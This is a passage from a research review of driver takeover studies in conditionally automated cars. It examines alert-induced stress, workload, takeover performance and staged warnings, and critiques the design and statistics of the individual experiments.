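One possible way to measure the burden of a takeover request is to compare requested takeovers with voluntary ones, which need no alert. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people wearing virtual reality headsets. One group made only voluntary takeovers, another made only requested ones, and a third made both. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX after each drive.

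Workload hardly differed between requested and voluntary takeovers. In the group that made both kinds, workload ratings were marginally higher for requested takeovers. The other two groups had almost identical median ratings, although ratings of voluntary takeovers varied more from person to person.

The driving differed much more. This table shows averages for first takeovers, measured over the four seconds after the driver took control:

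| | Voluntary | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 85 km/h | 76 km/h |
| Deceleration | 0.50 m/s² | 0.94 m/s² |
| Unsteadiness in speed control (index) | 0.84 | 1.45 |
| Unsteadiness in sideways movement (index) | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The table doesn't establish that requests unsettle drivers, because requests came when something such as a broken-down car blocked the road and the driver had to change lanes. Drivers who took over voluntarily didn't have to avoid anything. Some of the braking and swerving was therefore necessary to avoid the obstacle, and the study cannot show how much the alert contributed.

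Requested takeovers combined an alert with a hazard and an evasive manoeuvre, yet drivers rated them as barely more demanding. Perhaps neither the alert nor the hazard added much workload in virtual reality, where nobody could get hurt. The NASA-TLX ratings may also not reflect a short burst of demand, because participants rated a whole drive.

Ansar and Farooq conclude that experience with automated vehicles lowered the workload of voluntary takeovers but made no significant difference to requested ones. Yet in their regression for requested takeovers, people who were familiar with automated vehicles reported significantly more workload, as did people who had ridden in an automated shuttle. They may have expected the car to cope and been more surprised when it didn't, but this is speculative, and the regression explained only a quarter of the variation in workload. If this explanation is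 right, drivers who trust their cars most could find a sudden request the hardest to deal with.

### The alert, the hazard and the steering arrive together

*Quantifying Drivers’ Physiological Responses to Take-Over Requests in Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (Gruden, Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues, 2022) looked for the effect of an alert by comparing drivers' physical state just before it with their state just after. Thirty drivers travelled 13 km through a city in a moving simulator and could read, play on a phone or look around while the car drove. Three times, the car beeped and showed an icon to ask them to take over.

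The researchers counted a response as starting when a signal moved more than one standard deviation from its pre-alert average, and as ending when the signal had returned close to its overall average.

| Signal | Response starts, time after the alert | Response ends, time after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | 2.2 s | 9.4 s |
| Skin conductance | 7.7 s | 21.8 s |
| Heart rate | 16.2 s | 51.6 s |

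With a 7-second time budget, a driver playing Tetris would reach the obstacle before skin conductance changed noticeably by this standard. The slow response could therefore come from the beep, the sight of the obstacle, the effort of avoiding it or relief at having missed it.

Pupils respond sooner, but they also react to light. Gruden and colleagues assumed that all parts of the simulator screens were equally bright, which doesn't account for drivers looking up from a magazine or phone.

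Heart rate fell by about 2 percent in the 5 seconds after the alert, which would fit surprise better than startle. It then rose slightly above its earlier level in the 30-second average. Gruden and colleagues suspect that driving by hand caused the later rise, because Carsten and colleagues had found higher heart rates in manual driving than in automated driving. But Gruden and colleagues also cite a study by Stephenson and colleagues that found no significant difference in heart rate before and after a takeover.

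Drivers' reactions also varied widely. Skin conductance activity was on average 142 percent higher in the 20 seconds after the alert than before it, with a standard deviation of 342 percentage points. Gruden and colleagues hadn't yet corrected the recordings for errors such as a sensor slipping on the wrist, so measurement error may explain some of the variation.

In their experiment, drivers received the same takeover request when a pedestrian ran into the road, when the road no longer supported automation, and when there were no lane markings. Only the pedestrian was an immediate danger, but the researchers combined all three situations in their analysis. Separating them could have shown how much of the response depended on the danger, although 30 takeovers of each kind would have been enough to detect only a fairly large effect.

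### A control condition for the alert

To separate the alert from everything else, researchers would need drivers to hear it without a hazard and, in some cases, without having to steer. They could combine these conditions:

| Condition | Alert | Hazard | Driver steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary takeover | Harsh or mild | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover on a clear road | Harsh or mild | No | Yes, with the same lane change |
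| Cancelled request | Harsh or mild | No | No |
| Voluntary takeover | None | No | Yes, with the same lane change |

In the cancelled request, the car would sound the alert and then announce, about a second later, that it could continue by itself. The driver would not have done much by then, so any difference between the harsh and mild versions would come from the sound.

Suppose that on a clear road, skin conductance rose by 0.2 units after a mild alert and 0.5 after a harsh one, and that with an obstacle ahead it rose by 1.0 and 1.3. The harsh sound would add 0.3 in both situations, and the obstacle would add 0.8 with either alert. A researcher who tested only the harsh alert with the obstacle would measure a rise of 1.3 and might attribute all of it to the alert. If that last figure were 1.8 instead, the harsh sound would add 0.8 with an obstacle but only 0.3 without one, which would suggest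 that drivers find a harsh sound more stressful when they can see a reason for it.

Gomaa and colleagues used part of this design in 2025. They gave 37 drivers, about 25 years old on average, takeover requests 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself, but no hazard followed. Drivers took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel and rated their workload aloud after each takeover. They also completed a fully manual drive, which provided a baseline for their brain activity.

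This removes the hazard but not the time pressure, because drivers saw a countdown. The researchers kept the alert equally forceful throughout. They recommend giving drivers more time for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings and less time for hazardous events in simple surroundings. The second recommendation goes beyond their evidence, because every driver in their separate experiment with hazards had 7 seconds.

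Gomaa and colleagues' sample was also small for detecting subtle effects. They calculated that they needed about 34 drivers to detect a medium effect, which they gave as 0.25 standard deviations. But 0.25 is usually a medium effect on a different scale, where it equals 0.5 standard deviations when comparing two conditions. Thirty-four drivers are enough to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, but detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations would require about 128.

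Researchers also need to account for changes that would have happened without any alert. In the 2022 experiment by Gruden and colleagues, skin temperature climbed steadily as drivers got used to the simulator, and the researchers had to subtract that trend. *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025) describes the better approach of comparing the period after each stressful event with a period at a matching time when nothing happened.

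Even then, bodily signals were only moderately informative. Given one period after a stressful event and one uneventful period, a statistical model using these signals would correctly tell them apart about two times in three (a score of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers caution that the signals may reflect general arousal or the demands of driving.

Recording the driver's movements precisely would help separate stress from physical effort. In the 2026 experiment by Azimi and colleagues, the wristband measured arm movement 32 times a second, which is often enough to show when a driver reached for the wheel. But the simulator recorded steering and braking only once a second, which is too infrequent to show whether a fast reaction, such as a change in pupil size, came just before or just after the driver steered.

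Recent experiments have mostly varied factors other than how sudden or forceful the alert is. Liang and colleagues (2025) varied traffic, Gomaa and colleagues varied time and the position of the display, and Azimi and colleagues varied the hazard and the driver's task. None of them compared a harsh sound with a mild one.

One obstacle is the number of drivers needed. Drivers who hear several alerts on clear roads soon learn that nothing is wrong, so ideally each should hear only one. Researchers would then need about 350 drivers to detect a modest effect of alert harshness, and roughly 1,400 to detect whether a hazard increases that effect by the same amount.

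## Does a more stressed driver take over less well?

Drivers who are already highly stressed seem to steer less steadily after taking over, although only one small experiment has tested this directly. It's much less clear whether the burst of stress that follows an alert makes the takeover worse. Drivers whose heart rate rises more after an alert tend to take over less well, but a difficult takeover would itself make the heart beat faster.

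### Stress before and after the alert

A driver can be stressed before an alert for reasons that have nothing to do with the car, such as running late for a flight. Suppose the late driver's heart rate goes from 90 to 95 beats a minute after an alert, and a calm driver's goes from 65 to 85. The late driver may be more stressed throughout, but the calm driver reacted more strongly to the alert. A gentler alert could reduce only that reaction, not the stress that was there before it.

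Agrawal and Peeta (2021), in *Evaluating the impacts of situational awareness and mental stress on takeover performance*, measured heart rate (normalised so that people could be compared) and heart rate variability in 134 people in a driving simulator. They took the values just before the warning as signs of existing stress, and the changes afterwards as signs of added stress. They also used glances at the road during automated driving as a sign of situation awareness.

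They scored each takeover with the Takeover Performance Index, which they had introduced in *Evaluating the impacts of driver's pre-warning cognitive state on takeover performance* (2021). The index combines several driving measures of collision risk, the intensity of the driver's response and the quality of the car's path. Crashes alone would have been too rare to use, with only three in the 287 runs analysed in that paper.

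Researchers had usually analysed such measures one by one, although they depend on each other. For example, one driver might brake at 8 m/s² and stay at least 3 seconds from a collision, while another brakes at 3 m/s² and comes within 1.5 seconds. The first driver does better on collision risk but worse on intensity. An index combines the measures into one score per driver, but the ranking then depends on how much weight each measure gets.

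In the paper that introduced the index, Agrawal and Peeta had recorded the brain activity of 118 drivers. Agrawal, in the dissertation *Understanding the Cognitive and Psychological Impacts of Emerging Technologies on Driver Decision-Making*, explains that brain recordings are impractical on real roads, while a car could monitor the driver's heart and eyes as they drive. Of the six heart and eye measures, only one had a significant effect on the index:

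| Measure | Meant to reflect | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of glances at the road | Situation awareness | Not significant |
| Share of attention on the road | Situation awareness | Not significant |
| Heart rate before the warning | Existing stress | Not significant |
| Heart rate variability before the warning | Existing stress | Not significant |
| Change in heart rate after the warning | Added stress | Larger rise, lower index |
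| Change in heart rate variability after the warning | Added stress | Not significant |

One significant result out of six could easily be due to chance. If none of the measures had a real effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The result was in the expected direction. But if stress explained it, the change in heart rate variability should have shown something similar, unless that measure was too unreliable over such a short period.

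Even if the link is real, stress may not have caused the poorer takeovers. The takeover score deducts points for hard braking and swerving, and the effort and fright of doing either would also raise a driver's heart rate. In the 2022 experiment by Gruden and colleagues, heart rate didn't change noticeably until about 16 seconds after the alert, when most takeovers are already over. A more dangerous situation could also have caused both the faster heartbeat and the lower score.

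Agrawal and Peeta also found that the change in stress after the warning did not differ significantly between runs. This fits the effort explanation slightly better, because surprise at an alert should fade with practice, while the work of taking over stays about the same.

*Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked only at the period before the alert. In a fixed-base simulator, 42 drivers aged 23 to 53 each took over 21 times, always with 10 seconds' notice, to leave the motorway, avoid an accident or drive through fog. Before the alert, they either had no task or did one of six mental tasks, such as counting backwards from 3,000 in threes.

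The researchers averaged the drivers' heart, skin, breathing and eye measures over the two minutes before the alert, then used a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates many links at once. None of these measures had a direct link to takeover time or quality, and the indirect links were tiny. For example, the link between skin conductance and trust in the automation was −0.12, and the link between trust and takeover quality was 0.083. Multiplying them gives −0.01, so a driver whose skin conductance was one standard deviation above average would have a takeover quality only 0.01 standard deviations lower.

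Drivers who reported a higher workload took over more slowly, but not less well. The link was modest, with takeover time about 0.2 standard deviations longer for each additional standard deviation of workload. The drivers rated their workload after the takeover, so a difficult takeover may have influenced their ratings, even though the researchers had asked them to think back to the time before it. The statistical model also fell below the researchers' own minimum on one of six measures of fit to the data.

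### Inducing stress on purpose

Volunteers in a simulator may not differ much in how stressed they are, so researchers who only observe them could miss the effects of severe stress. Inducing stress avoids this problem and gives clearer evidence of whether stress affects how well drivers take over.

For the University of Nottingham master's thesis *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Liu (2026) tested 30 people under no, low or high acute stress in simulated motorway and city driving. Their answers to a standard anxiety questionnaire confirmed that they felt different levels of stress.

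High stress made drivers worse at keeping to their lane both on the highway and in the city. On the highway, it also made them drive more conservatively, but slowing down may be wise for a driver who feels shaken. In the city, high stress had no clear effect on the other measures.

This is the best evidence so far that stress can harm a takeover, and it is more convincing because lane keeping got worse in both settings. But the sample was small, and the work doesn't appear to have been published in a journal. Liu also induced the stress separately from the takeover request. An alert that caused as much stress might do the same harm, but the experiments on forceful alerts give little reason to think that ordinary alerts are that stressful.

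Liu then trained statistical models to recognise stress from the drivers' heart and skin signals. The best model was right 88 percent of the time for drivers it hadn't been trained on. It scored 0.90 on the measure used in *Tracking Driving Stressors*, where detection of brief stressful events scored 0.66. Deliberately induced stress may be easier to detect because it is stronger or lasts longer. A car that could recognise a stressed driver might give them more time to take over, but the brief effect of an alert would still be hard to detect.

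Researchers have also used film clips to induce negative emotions before takeovers. *Differences in driver takeover performance and physiological responses in conditionally automated driving* (2024) describes one such experiment, which focused on emotional instability in 42 drivers.

### Too little load and too much

Many psychologists expect some arousal to help. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, people perform best at a medium level of arousal and worse at either extreme. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* notes that researchers have applied this model to drivers' workload, mostly to explain why overloaded drivers do badly, and acknowledges that the model has caveats. Applied to takeovers, the model implies that drivers do worse when they are either bored or overloaded.

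If this is right, the same alert could help a drowsy driver and harm a busy one. The simplest formula for such a curve includes the square of the load:

$$\text{performance} = a + b \times \text{load} - c \times \text{load}^2$$

Suppose *a* is 40, *b* is 20 and *c* is 2, with load measured from 0 to 10. Performance is then 72 at a load of 2, 90 at a load of 5, and 72 again at a load of 8. A researcher who compared only loads of 2 and 5 would conclude that load improves performance, one who compared only 5 and 8 would conclude that it worsens performance, and one who compared only 2 and 8 would find no difference. An experiment therefore needs at least three levels of load to test the curve.

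This also makes the idea hard to disprove. If a task improves takeovers, a supporter can say that drivers had been underloaded, and if it makes them worse, that drivers were overloaded. To test the idea, researchers need to measure load separately from takeover performance and predict the load at which performance will peak.

The curve could explain why Wang and colleagues found no link between workload and takeover quality. They tested for straight-line relationships, so if some drivers were on the rising side of the curve and others on the falling side, the two effects could have cancelled out.

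The July 2026 experiment by Azimi and colleagues had three task conditions, enough to reveal a curve. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, drivers took an average of 15.1 seconds to complete the manoeuvre after no task, 14.6 after a conversation and 15.1 after a memory task. The shorter time after a conversation is in the direction the curve predicts, but the half-second difference is well within the margin of error. It's also unclear which condition had the lowest load, because drivers rated the memory task as less demanding than doing nothing.

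There may be a simpler reason why mental load often has no effect. In *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 37 drivers, 39 years old on average, in a moving simulator. The car's partial automation let them take their hands off the wheel. On one drive they watched the road, and on another they did a demanding memory task that left their eyes free. The vehicle ahead then braked, leaving 3 or 5 seconds before a collision.

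The memory task had no consistent effect on how quickly or how well drivers took over. With 3 seconds to respond instead of 5, drivers reacted faster but steered more erratically afterwards. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that braking for a car ahead is so well practised that it needs little thought. By their reasoning, mental load should do more harm when drivers must decide, for example, whether to change lanes.

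Earlier work gives this explanation some support. Goodridge and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which each increase in a memory task's difficulty added about 0.3 seconds to the time between starting to steer and crossing into the next lane. In another experiment, by Zeeb and colleagues, a mentally demanding task impaired takeovers when wind pushed the car sideways on a curve, but not when a vehicle cut in and braked.

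Liu's results are harder to explain this way. Experienced drivers normally keep to their lane without much thought, yet lane keeping suffered most under high stress. Either it takes more thought just after a takeover, or stress affects drivers differently than a mental task does.

Drivers' mental abilities may matter more than their workload at the time of the takeover. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory was the main factor in whether drivers avoided a collision, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Surprisingly, drivers who were better at holding back impulsive responses were more likely to crash. Researchers could mistake such lasting differences between drivers for effects of stress unless they test the same people under several levels of stress.

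In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues also propose an upside-down U, but it relates takeover outcomes to the time budget. They present it as a starting point for research and have not fitted it to data. It is therefore not evidence about workload or stress.

### The road and the manoeuvre

Stress and rough driving can occur together because the situation causes both. In *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 40 students with an average age of 23 took over from an automated car in a fixed-base simulator. Half had to change lanes to avoid an obstacle such as a stranded vehicle, and the other half had to steer through a curve. Each student took over twice in a city at 35 mph and twice on a highway at 60 mph.

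The alert always came 100 metres before the obstacle or curve because that was the range of the car's sensors. Students in the city therefore had 6.4 seconds to take over, while those on the highway had 3.7.

| Average | Lane change, city | Lane change, highway | Curve, city | Curve, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.05 s | 1.78 s | 2.87 s | 3.24 s |
| Largest combined acceleration | 3.44 m/s² | 6.56 m/s² | 3.79 m/s² | 2.70 m/s² |
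| Minimum time to collision | 1.63 s | 0.41 s | – | – |
| Skin conductance activity | 0.29 µS | 0.43 µS | 0.31 µS | 0.21 µS |
| Unsteadiness in lane position | 2.41 cm | 2.63 cm | 0.89 cm | 1.10 cm |

When students had to change lanes, they drove more harshly on the highway than in the city, came closer to a collision and had a stronger skin response. Four of the five crashes also happened there. On curves, students were instead smoother and calmer on the highway. The highway curve was gentler and had a hard shoulder, but following it at 60 mph took more sideways acceleration than following the city curve (about 1.2 m/s² compared with 0.8).

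Roughness and arousal rose and fell together, but the speed, the time available and the obstacle could have produced both, so the link doesn't establish that stress makes drivers rougher. The researchers also averaged the skin response from the alert until the driver handed control back to the car, so the average includes the effects of the manoeuvre.

Calmer drivers didn't do better on every measure. Students kept to their lane slightly less well on the highway than in the city, even on curves, where they were calmer on the highway.

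The results also complicate the earlier evidence about short time budgets, which may be stressful mainly when the driver can see something to hit. Students on the highway had 3.7 seconds to take over whether they faced an obstacle or a curve, yet their skin response was about twice as strong with an obstacle.

Goodridge and colleagues also argue that Du, Yang and Zhou analysed the eye data from their 2020 experiment as if repeated takeovers by the same driver came from different people. Doing so makes chance differences look significant, so the evidence that drivers blink less with a short time budget is weaker than it seemed. The 2024 analysis is less open to this objection because it gave each driver their own baseline.

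Azimi and colleagues found an even clearer separation between drivers' state and how they drove. Drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with a pedestrian and about 9 to get past a crashed car, and they braked harder for the pedestrian. Yet they rated the two hazards as about equally demanding, and their skin responses did not differ significantly. The secondary tasks changed drivers' ratings and skin responses but hardly affected how they drove.

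Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, tested 18 drivers who listened to music, watched videos or read news and summarised it aloud. Drivers took over more slowly and reported more workload in the city than on the highway. Summarising the news was associated with lower heart rate variability, a possible sign of stress, and with slower takeovers than listening to music. After exclusions, the main comparisons of takeover time included only 12 or 13 drivers, and only the difference between city and highway was statistically significant. The researchers did not measure takeover quality.

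### Spare capacity

A situation that overwhelms one driver can be well within another's ability. Spare capacity is a driver's ability to handle a task minus what the task demands. A driver who rates their ability at 7 and the demand at 5 has a spare capacity of 2. If they rated the demand at 8, it would be −1. Psychological explanations of stress involve a similar judgement about whether a person can cope.

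Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers on a simulated motorway. They first predicted performance in each takeover from the driver's characteristics, such as age, skill and driving style. They then added measures of situation awareness or spare capacity, based on questionnaires and eye movements, and checked how much the predictions changed.

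Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in the most reflexive actions. Overall, spare capacity affected takeover quality more than situation awareness did, including the car's path and the drivers' own ratings. If this holds up, making drivers more alert might speed up their first movement without improving what they do next.

However, drivers rated their ability and the demand after each takeover. A driver who had just had a near miss would probably report less ability and more demand, so the ratings may partly result from the takeover. As with heart rate, researchers would need a measure from before the manoeuvre to show that low spare capacity caused the poor driving.

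### From the alert to the takeover

To show that a harsh alert worsens takeovers through stress, researchers have to vary the alert, measure stress and connect that stress to the driving. Kraut and colleagues did most of this in 2023, but the assertive signal didn't increase stress, so they had no increase to connect to the driving.

Hu and Hu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of auditory takeover request signals frequency on drivers*, came closest to studying every step from alert to stress to takeover. Sixteen people in a simulated cockpit heard takeover requests made of beeps 0.2, 0.5 or 1 second apart, and had to take over immediately and change lanes. The researchers estimated acute stress from heart and skin signals in the 10 seconds after the alert.

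The rate of the beeps affected these signs of stress, unlike the assertive signals in the 2023 experiment. Hu and Hu report that the relationship followed Stevens' power law, a standard formula for how strongly people respond to a stimulus:

$$\text{response} = k \times \text{stimulus}^{a}$$

If the exponent *a* is 0.5, for example, beeping five times as fast makes the response about 2.2 times as strong. But Hu and Hu tested only three rates, and a formula with two adjustable numbers will fit almost any three points that rise smoothly.

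Their measures of stress are also questionable. One was the ratio of slow to fast rhythms in the heartbeat. The slow rhythms take about 7 to 25 seconds per cycle, so 10 seconds is too short to measure many of them. Drivers were also changing lanes during that time.

Stress did not correlate significantly with takeover time, steering speed, or how long drivers took to process information, according to the paper's abstract. However, the paper's highlights report a correlation between stress and absolute steering speed, and no significant effect of beep rate on takeover performance.

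This is weak evidence that stress is harmless, because the study had so few drivers. If each driver contributed one pair of measurements, the correlation would have had to be about 0.65 for Hu and Hu to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The drivers also knew they should change lanes, so stress had little chance to cause a bad decision.

No experiment has yet traced a poorer takeover to stress caused by a harsher alert. Such an effect could exist but be very small, because its size is the alert's effect on stress multiplied by the effect of stress on the takeover. If a harsh alert raised stress by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of stress lowered takeover quality by 0.2 standard deviations, the added stress would lower quality by only 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers who simply compared takeover quality between two groups would need about 8,700 drivers in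 total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

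## Do warnings given in stages lower workload and stress?

Drivers generally report less workload when a car warns them in stages, and a few experiments have also found less bodily stress. But in the experiments described in most detail, the staged warning also reached drivers much earlier than the single alert. Some or all of the benefit may therefore come from the extra notice.

A staged warning first prepares the driver and later asks for action, while a single-stage request comes without earlier warning. If the car will certainly need the driver, for example because the motorway is about to end, the first stage is a pre-alert. If the driver may not be needed, the first stage is a monitoring request, which only asks the driver to watch the road. A car approaching a zebra crossing could give a monitoring request, because there may be nobody on the crossing.

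An early warning could reduce surprise, interruption and time pressure, even if the final request is as loud and abrupt as before.

### A request to watch the road

Gold, Lorenz and colleagues tried monitoring requests in 2013, but could only compare the takeovers with those in one of their earlier experiments. In *Beyond mere take-over requests*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the same drivers with and without monitoring requests. They recruited 41 people, 30 years old on average, for a fixed-base simulator study in Munich. They excluded two who felt sick and one who had trouble understanding the system, and analysed data from the other 38.

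The drivers played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h. Each drive lasted about 14 minutes and included five zebra crossings. At two of them, pedestrians walked out from behind a bus stop or a truck.

On one drive, the car gave a monitoring request 12 seconds before every crossing, with a gong, the words "please monitor" and a yellow eye on the dashboard. If pedestrians appeared, a takeover request followed 5 seconds before the car would hit them. The takeover request was a sharp double beep and the words "please take-over". On the other drive, drivers got only the takeover request. About half the drivers started with each version.

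The takeover request was equally harsh on both drives, so any difference between them can't be due to a gentler sound. The monitoring request also couldn't have helped drivers see the danger sooner, because the pedestrians came into view only as the takeover request sounded.

Drivers rated their workload on the NASA-TLX after each drive:

| Rating out of 100 | Takeover request only | Monitoring request first | Statistically significant |
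|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 26.5 | 20.6 | Yes |
| Temporal demand | 36.7 | 25.3 | Yes |
| Effort | 22.6 | 13.6 | Yes |
| Frustration | 21.6 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 26.0 | 21.5 | No |
| Performance (low is good) | 17.0 | 14.4 | No |
| Physical demand | 16.9 | 15.0 | No |

The overall difference is a little under half a standard deviation, close to a medium effect. The biggest change was in how rushed drivers felt. Mental demand, the item closest to cognitive load, fell by less than 5 points, which could be due to chance.

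The paper probably has an error in one of these rows, because the six items average 23.5 and 17.3, not 26.5 and 20.6. The two drives differ by about 6 points either way.

The lower workload rating is more impressive because the monitoring requests interrupted the drivers' games at all five crossings, while the other version interrupted them only twice. However, drivers knew which version they were about to try, and 31 of the 38 preferred the one with monitoring requests. People who like a system may rate it as less demanding, and researchers can't keep drivers from noticing an extra alert. Lu and colleagues also didn't record heart rate or skin conductance, so their result applies to workload, not stress.

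The monitoring request also improved the takeovers. Drivers began braking 1.86 seconds after the takeover request, compared with 2.30 seconds without the monitoring request. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 6 metres in those 0.44 seconds. The minimum time to collision was 2.83 seconds with the monitoring request and 2.56 seconds without it.

Drivers' eye and hand movements help explain the faster braking. On average, they looked up 1.85 seconds after the monitoring request, so they had about 5 seconds to watch the road before the takeover request. Most also had a hand on the wheel by then, though they hadn't been asked to. Without the monitoring request, drivers looked up 1.76 seconds after the takeover request and had to start braking about half a second later.

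Peak braking did not differ significantly, at 8.4 m/s² with the monitoring request and 8.7 m/s² without it. Both values are close to the hardest braking that ordinary tyres allow on a dry road, so there was little room for a difference. The drivers also couldn't feel the braking in the fixed-base simulator.

When there were no pedestrians, drivers almost always let the car drive itself, braking unnecessarily in just 1 of 114 cases. Between crossings, they spent about the same share of their time looking at the road on both drives (18 and 16 percent).

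### When the takeover request never came

After these two drives, the same people drove a third time with monitoring requests. Nobody was at the first two crossings. At the last one, pedestrians walked out 7 seconds after the monitoring request, but the car gave no takeover request. Lu and colleagues had told the drivers that the car would give one only if it detected the danger.

Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. The other 35 braked in time, but later and harder than before. They began braking 2.37 seconds after the pedestrians appeared, compared with 1.82 seconds the last time they had received a takeover request. Their minimum time to collision fell from 2.91 to 1.98 seconds.

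With such a small sample, the true share of drivers who would crash could plausibly be from 2 to 21 percent. The drivers had received a takeover request at all four earlier crossings with pedestrians, so they had good reason to expect another. Some may also have been more willing to wait and see in a simulator than on a real road.

The three crashes show that a driver can be looking at a danger, with hands on the wheel, and still wait for the takeover request. Even so, the monitoring request probably prevented many more collisions than this reliance on the takeover request caused. Without any warning, most drivers would have been looking at Candy Crush when the pedestrians walked out, although the researchers didn't test a drive without either alert.

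### Twenty seconds of beeps

*Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars* (van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, 2017) tested a much longer warning. The 24 drivers, whose average age was 32.5, sat in a simulator with three large television screens. On half of the drives, they also had a phone task, either transcribing a video lecture or entering events in a calendar.

The car always played the spoken message "automation disabled" 1 second before handing over control. On some drives it also gave one of two pre-alerts, starting 20 seconds earlier. The first was short bursts of beeps at the start, after 10 seconds and after 19 seconds. The second was a pulse that quickened from about one beep a second to several, like a parking sensor.

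Each driver had 12 handovers, in situations such as fog, roadworks, a parked car or a dog running across the road. The researchers counted driving as unsafe if, for example, the driver left the road or went more than 10 mph over the speed limit.

| | No pre-alert | Repeated bursts | Quickening pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the road before the pre-alert, with phone task | 9% | 4% | 5% |
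| Time looking at the road in the last 20 seconds, with phone task | 23% | 49% | 54% |
| Average heart rate (beats per minute) | 69.8 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| First steering or braking input later than 0.6 s | 9 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Unsafe driving after the handover | 13 of 96 | 13 of 96 | 8 of 96 |

The pre-alerts clearly changed where drivers looked. They also made drivers put the phone down sooner. With the quickening pulse, drivers did so about twice as soon as with no pre-alert. Some drivers said they liked being able to finish what they were doing, which suggests the pre-alert made the interruption less disruptive.

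Drivers who were using the phone also slowed down sooner after the handover if they had received a pre-alert. Without the phone task, drivers slowed down at about the same time in all three conditions, presumably because they were already watching the road and had little to gain from a reminder.

The heart rate result is weak evidence of lower stress. The differences are statistically significant but less than one beat per minute, and the researchers say their finding needs replication. They suggest that drivers without a pre-alert found it stressful to have nothing to rely on, or had the extra work of continually checking the road themselves.

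The phone might also explain the difference. Heart rate was 1 beat per minute higher on drives with the phone task than without it. Drivers who received a pre-alert stopped using the phone earlier, so their average heart rate would have fallen slightly even if the pre-alert did not reduce stress. If this were the full explanation, the pre-alerts should have lowered heart rate only on drives with the phone task, but the researchers found no significant sign of that pattern.

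Safety improved less clearly than attention did. Repeated bursts more than doubled the time drivers spent looking at the road, but didn't reduce the number of unsafe segments. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 13 and 8 about a third of the time. Two-thirds of the unsafe segments involved the dog, which drivers may have struggled with however well prepared they were.

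Drivers were evenly split over which pre-alert they preferred. More of them found the quickening pulse highly annoying and disruptive, even though it had the best results on most measures. A manufacturer that chose the bursts to irritate drivers less would be choosing the pre-alert that had less effect.

Pre-alerts may have a drawback. As the top row of the table shows, drivers who expected a pre-alert looked at the road about half as often before it came. Lu and colleagues found no such drop, perhaps because their drivers always had at least 5 seconds' notice. Drivers with only 1 second's notice had a much stronger reason to keep checking the road.

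### Stress and situation awareness

The clearest claim that staged warnings reduce stress comes from a 2021 simulator experiment by Ma, Zhang and colleagues. Thirty-two people either played Tetris or monitored the automation, then took over after a single-stage or two-stage warning. With the two-stage warning, drivers had lower physiological stress and better situation awareness, took over better, and rated the system more acceptable.

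The abstract doesn't give the size of these differences, but the sample size sets a lower limit on them. If each driver tried only one kind of warning, the two groups had to differ by at least 0.7 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant. If each driver tried both, an average change of about 0.4 standard deviations was enough. The true effect could be smaller, because small experiments are most likely to find a significant difference when chance has exaggerated it.

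Ma and colleagues found lower stress with a staged warning, while Kraut and colleagues found no more stress with an assertive signal than with a mild one. These results suggest that the timing of the first warning may matter more for stress than how harsh the alert sounds. However, this is only tentative evidence because the two research groups used different alerts and situations.

A newer paper, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), tested three-stage requests in a car approaching a freeway exit where its automation stops working. The car first gave information, then a warning, and finally a command to take over. The 32 participants received these messages as speech, moving images or both, and the researchers compared the staged messages with a single-stage request.

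Drivers warned in three stages looked at the road sooner, took over faster, and reported less mental workload and more trust. This result is useful because a freeway exit is very different from a pedestrian stepping into the road, and a driver with plenty of time might not seem to need a staged warning.

Staged warnings improved performance most for women and for drivers who waited until the final command before responding. The second finding suggests that the early messages help even drivers who don't act on them, perhaps by prompting them to prepare mentally. However, drivers chose how long to wait, so those who waited may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how much they benefited. Dividing 32 people into smaller groups also makes chance findings more likely.

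When researchers time a takeover from the final command, staged warnings give drivers a head start because they have already heard two messages. This head start was clearly useful in the zebra crossing experiment, where the pedestrians appeared only when the takeover request sounded. Saving half a second matters far less at a freeway exit, so lower workload and a smoother handover are better reasons for using stages there.

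Some recent work is not yet enough to rank staged warnings against other kinds. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (November 2026) added a peppermint scent to some takeover requests that used beeps and no speech. An experimenter released the scent either with the request or 3 seconds before it. Technical problems left only 33 of 54 planned takeovers, from 18 drivers, and each version of the warning was tested in different traffic situations.

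Drivers recalled smelling the scent in only 2 of 8 takeovers when the experimenter released it early, compared with 8 of 13 when it came with the beep. Many drivers may therefore never have noticed the first stage. The researchers rightly treat their results as ideas for future experiments, not as evidence that one version is better than another.

### Cues and stages without a clear benefit

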